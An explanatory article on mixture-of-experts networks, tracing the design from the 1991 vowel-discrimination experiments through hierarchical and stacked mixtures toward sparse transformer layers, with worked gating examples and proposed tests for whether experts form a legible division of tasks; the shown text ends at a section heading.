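# Mixtures of experts from 1991 to sparse transformers: from dividing tasks to saving computation

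## What a mixture of experts is, and what a legible division of tasks would be

A mixture of experts is a neural network in which a small learned component, the gate, sends each input to one or a few of many parallel subnetworks, the experts, and adds up their outputs. The idea dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues had several small networks learn to divide a vowel-discrimination task in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Many of the largest language models now contain expert layers for a different reason. The layers let a model store a very large number of learned values while using only a fraction of them at any moment. In both cases, one might hope that the experts will be specialists whose jobs a person could list. How close the experts in a modern model come to this depends a good deal on how the model is built.

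### One gate, three experts, one input

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The weights are set by a method called gradient descent. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. Calculus then shows which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Training adjusts every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process over a huge number of examples, without anyone deciding what a particular weight should represent.

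Now take a network that has to produce a single number, and give it three experts, A, B and C, plus a gate. One input comes in. A returns 10, B returns 4 and C returns −2. The gate reads the same input and produces a score for each expert, say 2, 1 and 0. A standard function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total), which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is the weighted combination, 6.65 + 0.98 − 0.18, or about 7.45. In general, for an input *x*,

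$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ is the weight from the gate.

Suppose the right answer was 10. The slope of the output with respect to the score of expert *i* is $g_i(E_i - y)$, which is about +1.7 for A and about −0.85 for each of the others. So gradient descent raises A's score on inputs like this one and lowers the other two scores. It also adjusts each expert in proportion to its gate weight. A squared-error loss on the combined output pushes all three answers upward, even A's, which was already right. The 1991 design used a different loss to deal with this.

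In the example so far, all three experts run, so the gate saves no computation. The modern version keeps only the *k* highest scores. The usual method, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), is to set every other score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. With *k* = 2, A gets a weight of 0.731, B gets 0.269, and the output becomes 8.39. C contributes nothing to the output, so the computer can skip C's arithmetic, and C learns nothing from this input.

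Skipping parts of a network depending on the input is called conditional computation. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, compare it to ordinary software, where an operating system contains millions of lines of code but executes only a handful at any given time. Most neural networks, by contrast, run all their parts on every input.

### Where the experts sit in a language model

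Today's language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" two words earlier. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length.

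Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so every token carries a running total through the model, known as the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one block as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

with $r^{(l)}$ the residual stream at layer *l* and the two $\Delta r$ terms the updates from attention and from the feed-forward layer. After the last block, a final matrix converts the running total into a score for every possible next token.

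A dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, has one feed-forward network in each block. A sparse model has several, called experts, and a gate, often called a router, that chooses among them for each token. The attention sublayer is unchanged. Each expert layer has its own gate and its own experts. Mixtral, the open-weight model that Jiang and colleagues describe, has 32 layers with eight experts each, for a total of 256. The numbering of experts doesn't carry over between layers, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next.

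An expert in a transformer takes a partly processed vector and returns a correction to it, which later layers process further. It doesn't answer a question as a human consultant would, and its task, if it has one, may be an intermediate step that no ordinary word describes.

### Total and active parameters

A model's parameters are the weights it has learned. A sparse model, unlike a dense one, has two different parameter counts. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the weights it uses on one token.

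Suppose a layer has 64 experts of equal size and runs 4 of them on each token. If each expert has 10 million weights, the layer stores 640 million expert weights and uses 40 million, or one sixteenth, on each token. Doubling the number of experts to 128 while still running 4 doubles the stored expert weights but adds little computation, only what the gate needs to score the extra experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes this as decoupling total from active parameters.

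The same paper defines granularity as the width of an expert relative to the feed-forward layer of a comparable dense model. At a granularity of one quarter, the 4 active experts in the invented layer together need about as much computation as one ordinary feed-forward layer, and the 64 stored experts hold as many weights as 16 such layers.

A real model is slightly less sparse than its expert count implies, because attention always runs. Mixtral uses 2 of the 8 experts in a layer, or a quarter, for each token. From the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues publish, each expert in a layer has about 176 million weights, so the experts account for about 45 billion of the model's 47 billion total parameters and about 11 billion of its 13 billion active ones. The model uses the remaining parameters, a little under 2 billion, for every token, which raises the active share to 28 percent.

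Activating only some of the experts saves computation but not memory. Jiang and colleagues point out that the computation needed to run the model depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed to serve it depends on the total number. All the experts have to stay in memory because the router may send the next token to any of them. Routing also adds some overhead.

### One word for two purposes

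The design has therefore served two purposes. It can divide a task, so that each subnetwork can be simple because it handles only some of the cases, and it can save computation, so that a model can grow without a matching increase in computation per token. According to Scardapane and colleagues, the early mixtures combined models through soft gates, but when the idea returned in modern deep learning, the gate became sparse and the main goal was to increase the number of parameters. Herbst and colleagues also say that efficiency is the main reason for adopting the design today.

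The word "expert" has stayed in use, but its meaning has changed. In 1991 it meant a network that had learned to handle its own share of the cases. In a transformer it means one of several parallel blocks in a layer, whether or not that block has specialized. An engineer who designs a layer with 64 identical blocks calls them experts even before training, when their weights are still random.

Dividing tasks and saving computation are compatible aims. Sixty-four experts that all learned the same thing would waste memory, so there is some pressure for experts to differ even when efficiency is the only aim. But a language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, so training doesn't favor a split by topic over an equally predictive split along statistical lines that no person would think to draw. Developers also usually train the gate to spread tokens evenly across experts, which keeps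 the hardware busy but may or may not suit the way the work naturally divides. Scardapane and colleagues list as an open problem how far expert specialization matches anything humans can understand.

### Why safety researchers might care

Suppose a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens lay in five of its experts. A developer could delete those five before release or keep them for vetted users, and could log every time they ran. A dense model has no obvious divisions that would allow this, whereas a mixture of experts is already divided, and the gate's choices are discrete and easy to record. If the divisions are meaningful, that greatly helps anyone who has to inspect or restrict a model. If they only appear meaningful, they could be worse than no divisions, because a developer might delete the "pathogen experts" and wrongly announce that the capability is gone.

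Drexler (2019) offers a wider version of this hope in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues for picturing advanced AI as an open-ended collection of services, each optimized to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than as one agent with its own goals. Language translation is the model case. The system takes in text, returns text, and is then finished, however much it has to know about the world to translate well. Because a collection of services consists of identifiable components with different functions, developers can test each component separately, reuse the ones that have proved stable, and control what information each receives. Drexler argues that a black box doing the same work reproduces the structure of the task internally but hides its organization.

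A mixture of experts looks much more like one system partitioned into parts than like a set of services composed together, because a single loss trains all the experts and no one specifies what any of them is for. Drexler gives some support for the comparison with services, citing a 2017 translation system with thousands of experts as a case where a network trained on a seemingly indivisible task learned to divide the labour spontaneously. But in the same report he argues that structure comes from composing components, and warns against thinking of it as the partition of a unitary system. His services can be opaque on the inside because people can read and control what goes in and out of them. An expert takes in and puts out vectors of thousands of numbers, which people can't easily read or control. The division of labour inside a model could therefore be real and still offer few of the advantages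 that made services attractive.

### Four tests for a legible division

Scardapane and colleagues note that the field lacks benchmarks and metrics for this kind of question. The working definition that follows is this reference's own. A division of tasks is legible to the extent that its parts are:

- *Nameable*: a person can say what the part does.
- *Predictable*: the name forecasts which inputs use the part.
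- *Contained*: removing the part removes that function and little else.
- *Separable*: the part, or a small group of parts, does its job without the rest.

All four are matters of degree, and a part can pass one and fail the next.

Naming is the easiest test to pass, and the easiest to fool oneself with. If the twenty passages on which an expert is most active all concern chemistry, it is natural to call it a "chemistry expert". The prediction test checks whether that name can be used to predict when the expert will run. Suppose the invented layer processes 1.6 million tokens, 200,000 of them from chemistry texts, and the load is even, so each expert receives 100,000 tokens. If 60,000 of this expert's tokens are chemistry, it is strongly specialized, since chance would give 12,500. But 40 percent of its tokens come from other texts, and 70 percent of the chemistry tokens go to other experts,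 so someone who used the name to predict when the expert would run would be wrong most of the time.

Herbst and colleagues use a procedure that matches this pair of tests fairly closely. One language model reads text on which an expert is highly active and writes a label, and a second model then scores the label on examples the first did not see. They also point out that an expert selected by the gate may still return a vector close to zero, so a record of routing can overstate how much an expert does.

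For the same reason, it helps to distinguish routing specialization from functional specialization. Routing specialization is the degree to which an expert receives a distinctive set of inputs. Functional specialization is the degree to which it has a distinctive effect on the model's output. Routing specialization alone can support names and predictions, but containment and separability also require functional specialization.

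To test containment, a researcher switches the expert off and measures what gets worse. The test can fail because other tasks get worse too, which means the expert was also doing other things. It can also fail because hardly anything gets worse. The gate sends the blocked expert's tokens to the next-ranked expert, and if that expert handles them well, the function was never in one place. This second failure is the dangerous one for a developer who wants to remove a capability, because the model still has it with the expert switched off.

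Separability is tested by the opposite operation, which keeps the part and switches off the other experts, leaving attention and the other shared components in place. Containment doesn't guarantee separability, just as removing a fuse puts out a lamp although the fuse itself gives no light. Separability doesn't guarantee containment either, because a group of experts may handle chemistry well on its own while a second group could do the same, so that deleting the first would leave the ability intact. Separability would be useful to someone who wanted to extract from a large general model a small chemistry model that takes little compute to run. *EMO* (2026) trains for it directly by confining all the tokens of a document to one pool of experts.

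The definition allows for a small group of experts because a single expert may be the wrong unit. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 experts from the 64 in one layer, and a function could belong to a recurring combination without belonging to any single expert in it. The group has to be small because every function of a model would count as separable if the group could include all the experts.

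## The 1991 design: separate networks competing for training cases

The 1991 design was meant to fix a problem that arises when one network learns several jobs at once. Every training case adjusts the same weights, so a case from one job may raise a weight that a case from another job then lowers, undoing some of the progress on the first. Jacobs and colleagues call this interference and blame it for slow learning and poor results on new cases.

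Separate networks avoid the conflict. If the gate sends a case to one expert and the answer is wrong, the correction changes only that expert and the gate, so the other experts keep what they have learned. This is easy to arrange when someone knows the subtasks in advance and can sort the training cases by hand. Jacobs and colleagues wanted a system that would learn to sort the cases itself, using only the inputs and correct answers.

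### Forerunners that blended their experts

Two earlier systems were similar to the 1991 design. In *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, Hampshire and Waibel (1989) built a system to distinguish the consonants b, d and g as spoken by six people. They trained one module on each speaker, then trained a gate to combine the modules' answers. The combined system identified 98.4 percent of the consonants correctly, compared with 95.9 percent for a single network trained on all six speakers.

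The gate never received the speaker's identity, and it learned its weights only from errors in the final answer. Hampshire and Waibel report in *The Meta-Pi Network* that the gate selected a single module for fewer than 30 percent of utterances and more often mixed several. After training, it never used the module trained on a man identified as MHT for any speaker, yet the system recognized 99.8 percent of MHT's consonants by combining the modules of the other men. Each module could be named for the training data a person had chosen for it, but the MHT module's name did not indicate when the gate would use it.

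Jacobs, Jordan and Barto went further with a system that learned how to allocate cases to experts. They applied it to a pair of vision tasks, identifying an object in an image (the "what" task) and locating it (the "where" task). In the 1991 paper, Jacobs and colleagues wrote that this system also measured the error of the experts' blended output, and that it needed extra penalty terms in the loss to encourage solutions with only one active expert. They looked for a loss that would produce that result without the penalties.

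### Three losses

Write $o_i$ for the answer of expert *i*, $g_i$ for its gate weight and $d$ for the desired answer. Both forerunners added up the weighted answers and compared the sum with the desired answer:

$$L_{\text{blend}} = \Big\|\,d - \sum_i g_i\,o_i\,\Big\|^2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. When the answers are single numbers, the expression is just the squared difference.

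Under this loss, each expert has to cancel the error left by the others. Suppose the desired answer is 0 and two experts with equal gate weights answer 1.5 and −1.5. Their blend is 0, so the loss is zero even though each expert is wrong. If one expert changes, the leftover error changes too, which gives the other a new target. Jacobs and colleagues grant that this coupling makes the experts cooperate nicely, but object that it tends to produce solutions in which many experts contribute to every case.

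Blending can even push a good expert's output away from the right answer, as it did with expert A in the earlier three-expert example. The lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, illustrate this with a picture.

The paper's first alternative supposes that the gate picks a single expert at random, with the gate weights as the probabilities. The loss is the squared error to expect from that pick:

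$$L_{\text{pick}} = \sum_i g_i\,\|d - o_i\|^2$$

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer. The errors of the experts at 1.5 and −1.5 no longer cancel out, so the loss is 2.25 and both experts move toward 0. A change in one expert can still affect the others indirectly by changing the gate's weights, but it can't reverse the direction of another expert's correction.

Jacobs and colleagues say that this loss works in practice. For their experiments they used a different one that worked better:

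$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}$$

The formula comes from a statistical model called a mixture of Gaussians. Each expert's answer is treated as the center of a bell curve (a Gaussian), with nearby answers likely and distant ones unlikely. The gate weights set each curve's share of the total probability. Adding the weighted curves gives a probability density over all possible answers, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that density at the correct answer, apart from a constant. In an ordinary mixture model, the proportions are fixed, and the centers are fixed points that mark clusters in the data. The 1991 design replaces each fixed center with a network, so the center moves with the input, and replaces the fixed proportions with a gate.

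### How hard each loss pushes an expert

The derivative of a loss with respect to an expert's answer shows how strongly one training case pushes that answer. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so with the signs reversed the pushes are:

$$\text{blend: } 2g_i\Big(d-\sum_j g_j o_j\Big) \qquad \text{pick: } 2g_i\,(d-o_i) \qquad \text{mix: } h_i\,(d-o_i)$$

where

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j g_j\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_j\|^2}}$$

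The derivative of the mixture loss follows from the chain rule. Differentiating the logarithm puts the whole sum in the denominator, and differentiating the exponential produces the factor $(d-o_i)$.

Take a desired answer of 0 and two experts that answer 1.5 and 3, with gate weights of one half each. All the pushes are toward 0, and their sizes are:

| Loss | Push on the expert at 1.5 | Push on the expert at 3 |
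|---|---|---|
| Blend | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pick | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mix | 1.45 | 0.10 |

The blended loss corrects both experts equally because it contains only the error of their average, 2.25. The pick loss corrects each expert in proportion to its own error, so the worse expert learns twice as fast as the better one. This hinders specialization because early in training, while the gate weights are still equal, each case changes the expert least suited to it the most.

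The mixture loss multiplies each expert's error by its responsibility $h_i$, which depends on how well that expert did compared with the others. Here the bell curves have heights of about 0.325 and 0.011 at the correct answer, so the better expert gets 0.967 of the responsibility and the worse one gets 0.033. Although the worse expert has twice the error, it has only about a thirtieth of the better expert's responsibility, so the case hardly changes it and it can still become good at something else.

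Jacobs and colleagues state this ordering only for equal gate weights and errors larger than 1. With equal weights, the push is proportional to $r\,e^{-r^2/2}$ for an error of size *r*, which rises until *r* reaches 1 and then falls. Two experts with errors of 0.2 and 0.5 would get pushes of about 0.11 and 0.24, so the worse one would again learn faster. What counts as a large error depends on the width of the bell curves, which a designer can change. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, set the width to 0.25 instead of 1. At that width, the expert with an error of 0.2 gets roughly twice the push of the expert with an error of 0.5.

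The quantity $h_i$ also trains the gate. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008) derives the training rule step by step and explains it with Bayes' rule. The gate weight $g_i$ is the probability, given only the input, that expert *i* is the right one for this case. The responsibility $h_i$ is the same probability once the correct answer is also known. Training changes the gate's score for each expert in proportion to $h_i - g_i$. In the example, the better expert's score rises in proportion to 0.967 − 0.5 = 0.467, and the other expert's score falls by the same amount. The gate stops changing when $g_i$ matches $h_i$.

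Together the two rules form a feedback loop. An expert that does slightly better on some kind of case learns more from it and gets a higher gate weight on similar cases, which increases its share of the learning next time. "Competition" in the 1991 papers refers to this loop. Nowlan and Hinton report that by the end of training the gate nearly always gives one expert a weight close to 1. Interference has mostly gone by then, because each expert receives corrections only for its own cases.

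Hinton and colleagues stress that the aim is to group cases whose relation between input and output one simple model can capture, rather than cases whose inputs look similar. An expert may therefore handle inputs that look nothing alike if one rule covers them, while similar inputs may go to different experts if they call for different rules. This makes experts harder to name, since people tend to name a group by what its members have in common on the surface. The difficulty is limited because the gate has to choose from the input before any answer is known, so it can only learn divisions that show in the input somehow.

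### Four vowels in two pairs

Jacobs and colleagues tested the design on recordings of 75 men, women and children saying words that begin with h and end with d. The system had to identify which of four vowels was spoken, using only the first and second formants, which are frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. When plotted by formant, the vowels form two well-separated pairs. The vowels in "heed" and "hid" overlap, and so do the other two, which the paper writes as [a] and [A].

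Each expert could only draw one straight line across the plot and put one class on each side. The experimenters compared mixtures of 4 or 8 such experts with ordinary networks of 6 or 12 hidden units, chosen to have roughly the same number of weights. They trained on 50 speakers, tested on the other 25, and ran each system 25 times.

| System | Test accuracy | Average passes through the training data |
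|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures were no more accurate than the single networks. Every system classified 88 percent of the training cases and 90 percent of the test cases correctly, and the paper explains that small changes in the dividing lines didn't change which examples were misclassified. The mixtures did learn faster, reaching the same squared error in about half as many passes through the training data. Going from four experts to eight shortened training slightly, while going from 6 hidden units to 12 in the single network lengthened it. All the systems used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, chosen for each after a limited search, so the result shows faster learning only under a basic method that later practice improved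 on.

In cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, a recent reimplementation collected in *Hinton Problems* (2026), a mixture of four experts needed about 22 passes to reach 90 percent accuracy, while an ordinary network needed about 12. This is a weak test of the 1991 claim because the reimplementation updated the weights after every 32 cases instead of once per pass, used a different form of the loss, and measured time to a given accuracy instead of a given squared error. It wrongly attributes the discrepancy to the original system taking in about 100 numbers per vowel, when the original took in two. The reimplementation is more useful as a check on the division of labor because, as in the original, its gate stopped using two of the four experts and split the front vowels from the back vowels between the remaining two.

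In the original paper, the gate starts by giving every expert the same weight, so they all receive errors from all four vowels and drift toward the best single line for the whole problem. Small differences between the experts then grow. In one run with eight experts, expert 5 began to receive more error from the "heed" and "hid" pair and moved toward the best line for separating those two. Experts 4 and 6 both moved toward the best line for the other pair, [a] and [A], and then spread apart, because two straight segments follow the slightly curved boundary between those vowels better than one.

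The other five experts in that run did nothing. In every simulation, whether it started with four experts or eight, all but two or three experts ended with gate weights of practically zero on every case. The loop can cause this because an expert with almost no gate weight receives almost no corrections, so it has little chance to improve and win back cases. Jacobs and colleagues remark, without treating it as a failure, that the system tends to use as few experts as it can. Nowlan and Hinton count the effect as an advantage, because this automatic pruning often left fewer than half of the original parameters in use and helped the mixtures handle new speakers. Designers who later wanted experts for their storage capacity saw idle experts as waste and tried to prevent them.

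Jacobs and colleagues rejected blending the experts' outputs during training, but they did blend them when scoring the finished system. They combined the probabilities from all the experts in the proportions given by the gate and took the most probable vowel. When one gate weight is close to 1, the result hardly differs from using that expert alone. Later mixtures brought blending back into training.

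### Ten vowels, and what the gate could see

The four-vowel task was easy because the vowels fall into two obvious pairs. Nowlan and Hinton also tested the design on all ten vowels in the recordings, which came from 32 men, 28 women and 15 children. These classes overlap heavily because a child's formants for one vowel can coincide with a man's for another. Nowlan and Hinton also varied the gate's input. In one version, the gate and the experts both received the two formants. In the others, the experts received only the formants and the gate received only facts about the speaker. The ordinary network used for comparison always received all the inputs.

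| Extra information about the speaker | Test error, mixture | Test error, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None (formants only) | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Range of the speaker's formants | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both category and range | 6.2% | 16.1% |

These are averages over 20 tests, each on ten speakers left out of training. The mixture was clearly more accurate here, unlike in the four-vowel experiment. With formants only, the ordinary networks got 21.8 percent wrong even on their training data, which is worse than the mixture did on new speakers, so their errors didn't come just from memorizing the training speakers. Training had failed to find a good solution, and Nowlan and Hinton say that the overlap between classes makes good solutions very hard to find by gradient descent. The gap therefore shows that a mixture was easier to train with the methods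 of the time, not that a single network couldn't represent a good solution.

The best mixture result was also partly due to the training procedure its designers chose. To combine the two kinds of speaker information, Nowlan and Hinton first trained three experts using the category alone, then copied them and let the copies specialize further once the gate received the formant range. They tried various techniques to do something similar with a single network but found it difficult because it had no separate parts to copy.

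After training each system, they assigned every case to the expert with the highest gate weight and examined the resulting groups. When the gate received formants as input, the groups corresponded to tongue position. In every simulation, one expert received all four front vowels, which are made with the tongue pushed forward. The high back vowels tended to stay together, as did the low back vowels, but several experts shared each group, and how they divided it sometimes varied between runs.

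When the gate saw the identity of the speaker instead, the groups followed the kind of voice. Nowlan and Hinton publish a typical grouping as percentages, which convert to these numbers of speakers:

| Expert | Men | Women | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This gate received only a separate marker for each of the 75 speakers, with no labels for men, women or children, so it learned the rough grouping by sex and age during training. This is probably the best evidence in the early papers that competition can produce a division that isn't already in the inputs.

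The vowel recordings could be divided in more than one way, and the choice of input to the gate limited which kinds of specialist were possible. With the same voices and the same ten vowels, one gate divided the cases by tongue position and another divided them by speaker. A gate given only the speaker's identity cannot sort by vowel, even if that would be useful, because its weights are the same for every word that person says.

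### Tasks that came with a label

The gate's input mattered even more when Jacobs and Jordan tested the 1991 design on the "what" and "where" tasks in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. One of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, along with a signal indicating which task to perform. The gate received only that signal, so the only way it could divide the cases was by task.

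Jacobs and Jordan did not assign the tasks to particular experts. They supplied three experts, with 36 hidden units, 18 hidden units and none. With these images, a network without hidden units can solve "where" but not "what", so the most suitable division would give "where" to the simplest expert and "what" to one of the larger ones. One large expert could also have learned both tasks, or the two large ones could have taken one task each. In every simulation, the expert without hidden units took "where" and one of the larger experts took "what". Competition had matched each task to a suitable kind of network, which the signal alone could not have done.

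In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm with two joints had to follow a path while carrying various loads. The gate received the name of each load but not its mass. The six experts divided the loads into mass categories such as light, medium and heavy, and the mixture learned much faster than a single network. As with the 75 speakers, the gate grouped arbitrary markers by a property that mattered for the task.

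Both experiments assume that separate networks are worth having. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* later questioned this using the same "what" and "where" images. The argument depends on the loss. A common type of output unit uses an S-shaped curve to keep its result between 0 and 1, and this curve is nearly flat at both ends. Under squared error, the size of the correction depends on the curve's slope, so an output that is completely wrong gets hardly any correction. If interference between tasks drives an output to the wrong end, it tends to stay there. With cross-entropy, another loss, the slope cancels out of the formula, so badly wrong outputs get large corrections.

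Bullinaria ran simulated evolution on populations of 100 networks. Selection favored those that learned all 81 images fastest, and both the loss and the share of hidden units reserved for each task could change over the generations. The populations evolved almost pure cross-entropy and hidden units shared by both tasks, with no separate modules. This happened with as few as 9 hidden units and as many as 1,000. Separate modules appeared when Bullinaria limited how many connections the networks could have. For one other pair of tasks, they appeared whatever the limit, and even without one. So interference is real, but how much it harms learning depends on the loss and the task, and sharing hidden units sometimes works better than separating them.

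Bullinaria adds that it is hard to set up a gated mixture without building in a bias toward modules. The "what" and "where" experiment is a fair example, because the gate's only input was the task and a spare expert happened to suit the easier one. The result shows that competition can allocate tasks sensibly when the structure favors a division, but it is weaker evidence that a network without such a structure would have divided the work.

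### How legible the early divisions were

The jobs of most early experts were easy to name. Each case had only two numbers as input, so the researchers could plot every case and every dividing line on one sheet of paper instead of guessing an expert's job from a handful of examples. Some names would have been clumsy, though. Two experts shared the curved boundary between [a] and [A], and the only way to distinguish them is to say that one handled the left part of the curve and the other the right.

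The labels did not always predict which expert would handle a case. In the grouping by speaker, "men" is a good label for expert 5, which took 27 of the 32 men and only five other people. "Women" describes 12 of expert 8's 13 speakers, but the other 16 of the 28 women went to different experts, eight of them to the one that took most of the children. The label would therefore have predicted the wrong expert for most women. The experts may have been dividing up a continuous range of voices that the categories of men, women and children describe only roughly. In the "what" and "where" experiment, prediction was perfect, but only because the gate's input was the name of the task.

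None of these studies switched off a trained expert to see what would get worse, so containment is inferred from the design. The experts shared no weights. If one network does "what" and another does "where", deleting the second leaves the first intact, but the system can no longer locate objects because no other expert has learned to. The argument is weaker for the two experts that shared a boundary. Their lines were close together, so if one had been deleted and the gate had sent all the cases to the other, the remaining expert would probably have made only a few more mistakes.

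Nowlan and Hinton measured separability directly, although for another reason. Their gate relied on speaker identity, so it could not choose an expert for a new speaker. They instead chose one expert by hand for each new speaker, using a single recording of each of three vowels, and tested that expert alone on the speaker's other 17 recordings. The error was 6.4 percent, not far above the full mixture's 4.6 percent on speakers it had trained on. One expert with 25 hidden units could therefore recognize all ten vowels from a new speaker without the other nine experts.

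It could do so because each expert in the early mixtures was a complete network that took in the raw input and gave a finished answer, a vowel or a location, which a person could check without the rest of the system. The mixture loss also required every expert in use to be right by itself. And the researchers already knew a lot about how their problems were structured, such as which vowels overlap and how voices differ, so they could recognize a sensible division.

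## How the mixture became a layer for saving computation, 1994 to 2017

In the early mixtures, the gate and the experts made up the whole system, and each expert gave a finished answer. By 2017, a mixture could be one layer in the middle of a larger network, with thousands of experts, only four of which ran on each word. Two lines of research led to this design. One made the mixture deeper, first as a tree and then as a stack of layers. The other, conditional computation, began with the problem of how much computation large networks need and was not specifically about experts.

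### A tree of experts

In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1994) arranged several gates in a tree. The gate at the top splits the total weight among branches, a gate on each branch splits that branch's share again, and the experts are at the tips. An expert that gets half the weight of a branch weighted 0.6 has a weight of 0.3 in the final output. Each expert only computes weighted sums of the inputs and, for classification, applies a fixed curve to the result. The gates are equally simple, so the system can represent a complicated function only by dividing the inputs into enough regions.

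The design resembles decision-tree methods from statistics such as CART, which cut the inputs into regions and fit a simple function inside each one. Jordan and Jacobs note that these methods often train orders of magnitude faster than neural networks, but that dividing the data has a price. The function for each region depends on fewer cases, so it varies more with the accidents of the sample. Their remedy is to make the boundaries soft, so that a case near a boundary counts toward both sides. With two experts, the gate weight of the first is

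$$g_1(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_1-v_2)\cdot x}}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the gate's learned weights for the two experts. If the difference between them is large, $g_1$ jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at the boundary. If it is small, $g_1$ changes gradually and both experts contribute over a wide band. If it is zero, the output is the same fifty-fifty average everywhere.

The tree blends its experts' outputs, which smooths the boundaries between their regions. Jordan and Jacobs trained it as in the 1991 paper, by maximizing the probability of the correct answers under a mixture model, which requires each expert to produce the whole answer. Training on the error of the blended output, which the 1991 paper had criticized, would have pushed the experts to cancel one another's errors.

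Jordan and Jacobs had trained an earlier version of the tree by gradient steps in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*. The 1994 paper uses expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the network fixed and computes how responsible each expert is for each training case, multiplying the responsibilities along the path to that expert. The second keeps the responsibilities fixed and refits the gates and experts. When the task is to predict a number, refitting an expert is a weighted least-squares problem, like drawing the best straight line through points when some count more than others. A formula gives the answer directly, without thousands of small adjustments.

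Every expert in the tree runs on every input, and the aim is still to divide a task. The direct solution also requires simple experts, so it isn't available when the experts are parts of a deep network, which is how they were used next.

### Experts inside a deep network

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, put one mixture on top of another, each with its own gate:

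$$z^1 = \sum_i g^1_i(x)\,f^1_i(x) \qquad\qquad z^2 = \sum_j g^2_j(z^1)\,f^2_j(z^1)$$

Here $f^1_i$ and $f^2_j$ are the experts of the first and second layers, and a final layer turns $z^2$ into probabilities for the possible answers. With four experts in each layer, the network has 8 experts but 16 ways to pair a first-layer expert with a second-layer one. Each additional layer of four experts would multiply the number of combinations by four.

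Stacking changes the information available for training an expert. In 1991, the training data included a correct answer for every case, and the loss could compare each expert's own answer with it. But $z^1$ is only an intermediate result with no known correct value, so the 1991 loss can't be used for experts inside a network. The first-layer experts are trained only from the error at the final output, which reaches them through their weighted sum.

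The network still learned to divide the work among its experts. Eigen and colleagues took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, shifted each one at random by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, and trained the network to name the digit. They then averaged the gate weights by position and by digit. In the first layer, the weights varied with the digit's position but hardly at all with which digit it was, so the layer had "where" experts. The second layer had "what" experts, because its weights depended on the digit and hardly changed with position. Digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3 and 5, tended to go to the same expert in the second layer.

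These jobs are easy to name, and the input did not identify them, whereas the input in the earlier "what" and "where" experiment included a task signal. But the researchers had made the images from two independent factors, a digit and a shift, which the experts could separate cleanly. They also trained a network with 4 experts in its first layer and 16 in its second on about a million short speech samples. Each combination of experts seemed to handle a distinct portion of the sounds, but Eigen and colleagues found these portions harder to interpret than the digit groups.

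Specialization didn't improve accuracy. At two of the four network sizes in the digit experiment, the stacked mixture made more test errors than a version with only one expert in its second layer (1.42 against 1.33 percent at the largest size). An ordinary network with the same number of parameters beat the mixture at three of the four sizes. On speech, all three models had a test error of about 55 percent.

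Eigen and colleagues also had to keep all the experts in use. Under plain gradient descent, the same feedback loop as in 1991 let the experts that did best on the first few examples overpower the rest. To prevent this, they kept a running total of the weight given to each expert. Whenever an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a set margin, they set its weight for the current example to zero. They removed this rule for a final phase of training.

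All the experts still ran on every input, so the design saved no computation. Eigen and colleagues described it as a step toward large models that compute only part of themselves for each input. They wrote in their conclusion that the mixture would have to use only the top few experts to achieve this.

### More capacity for the same computation

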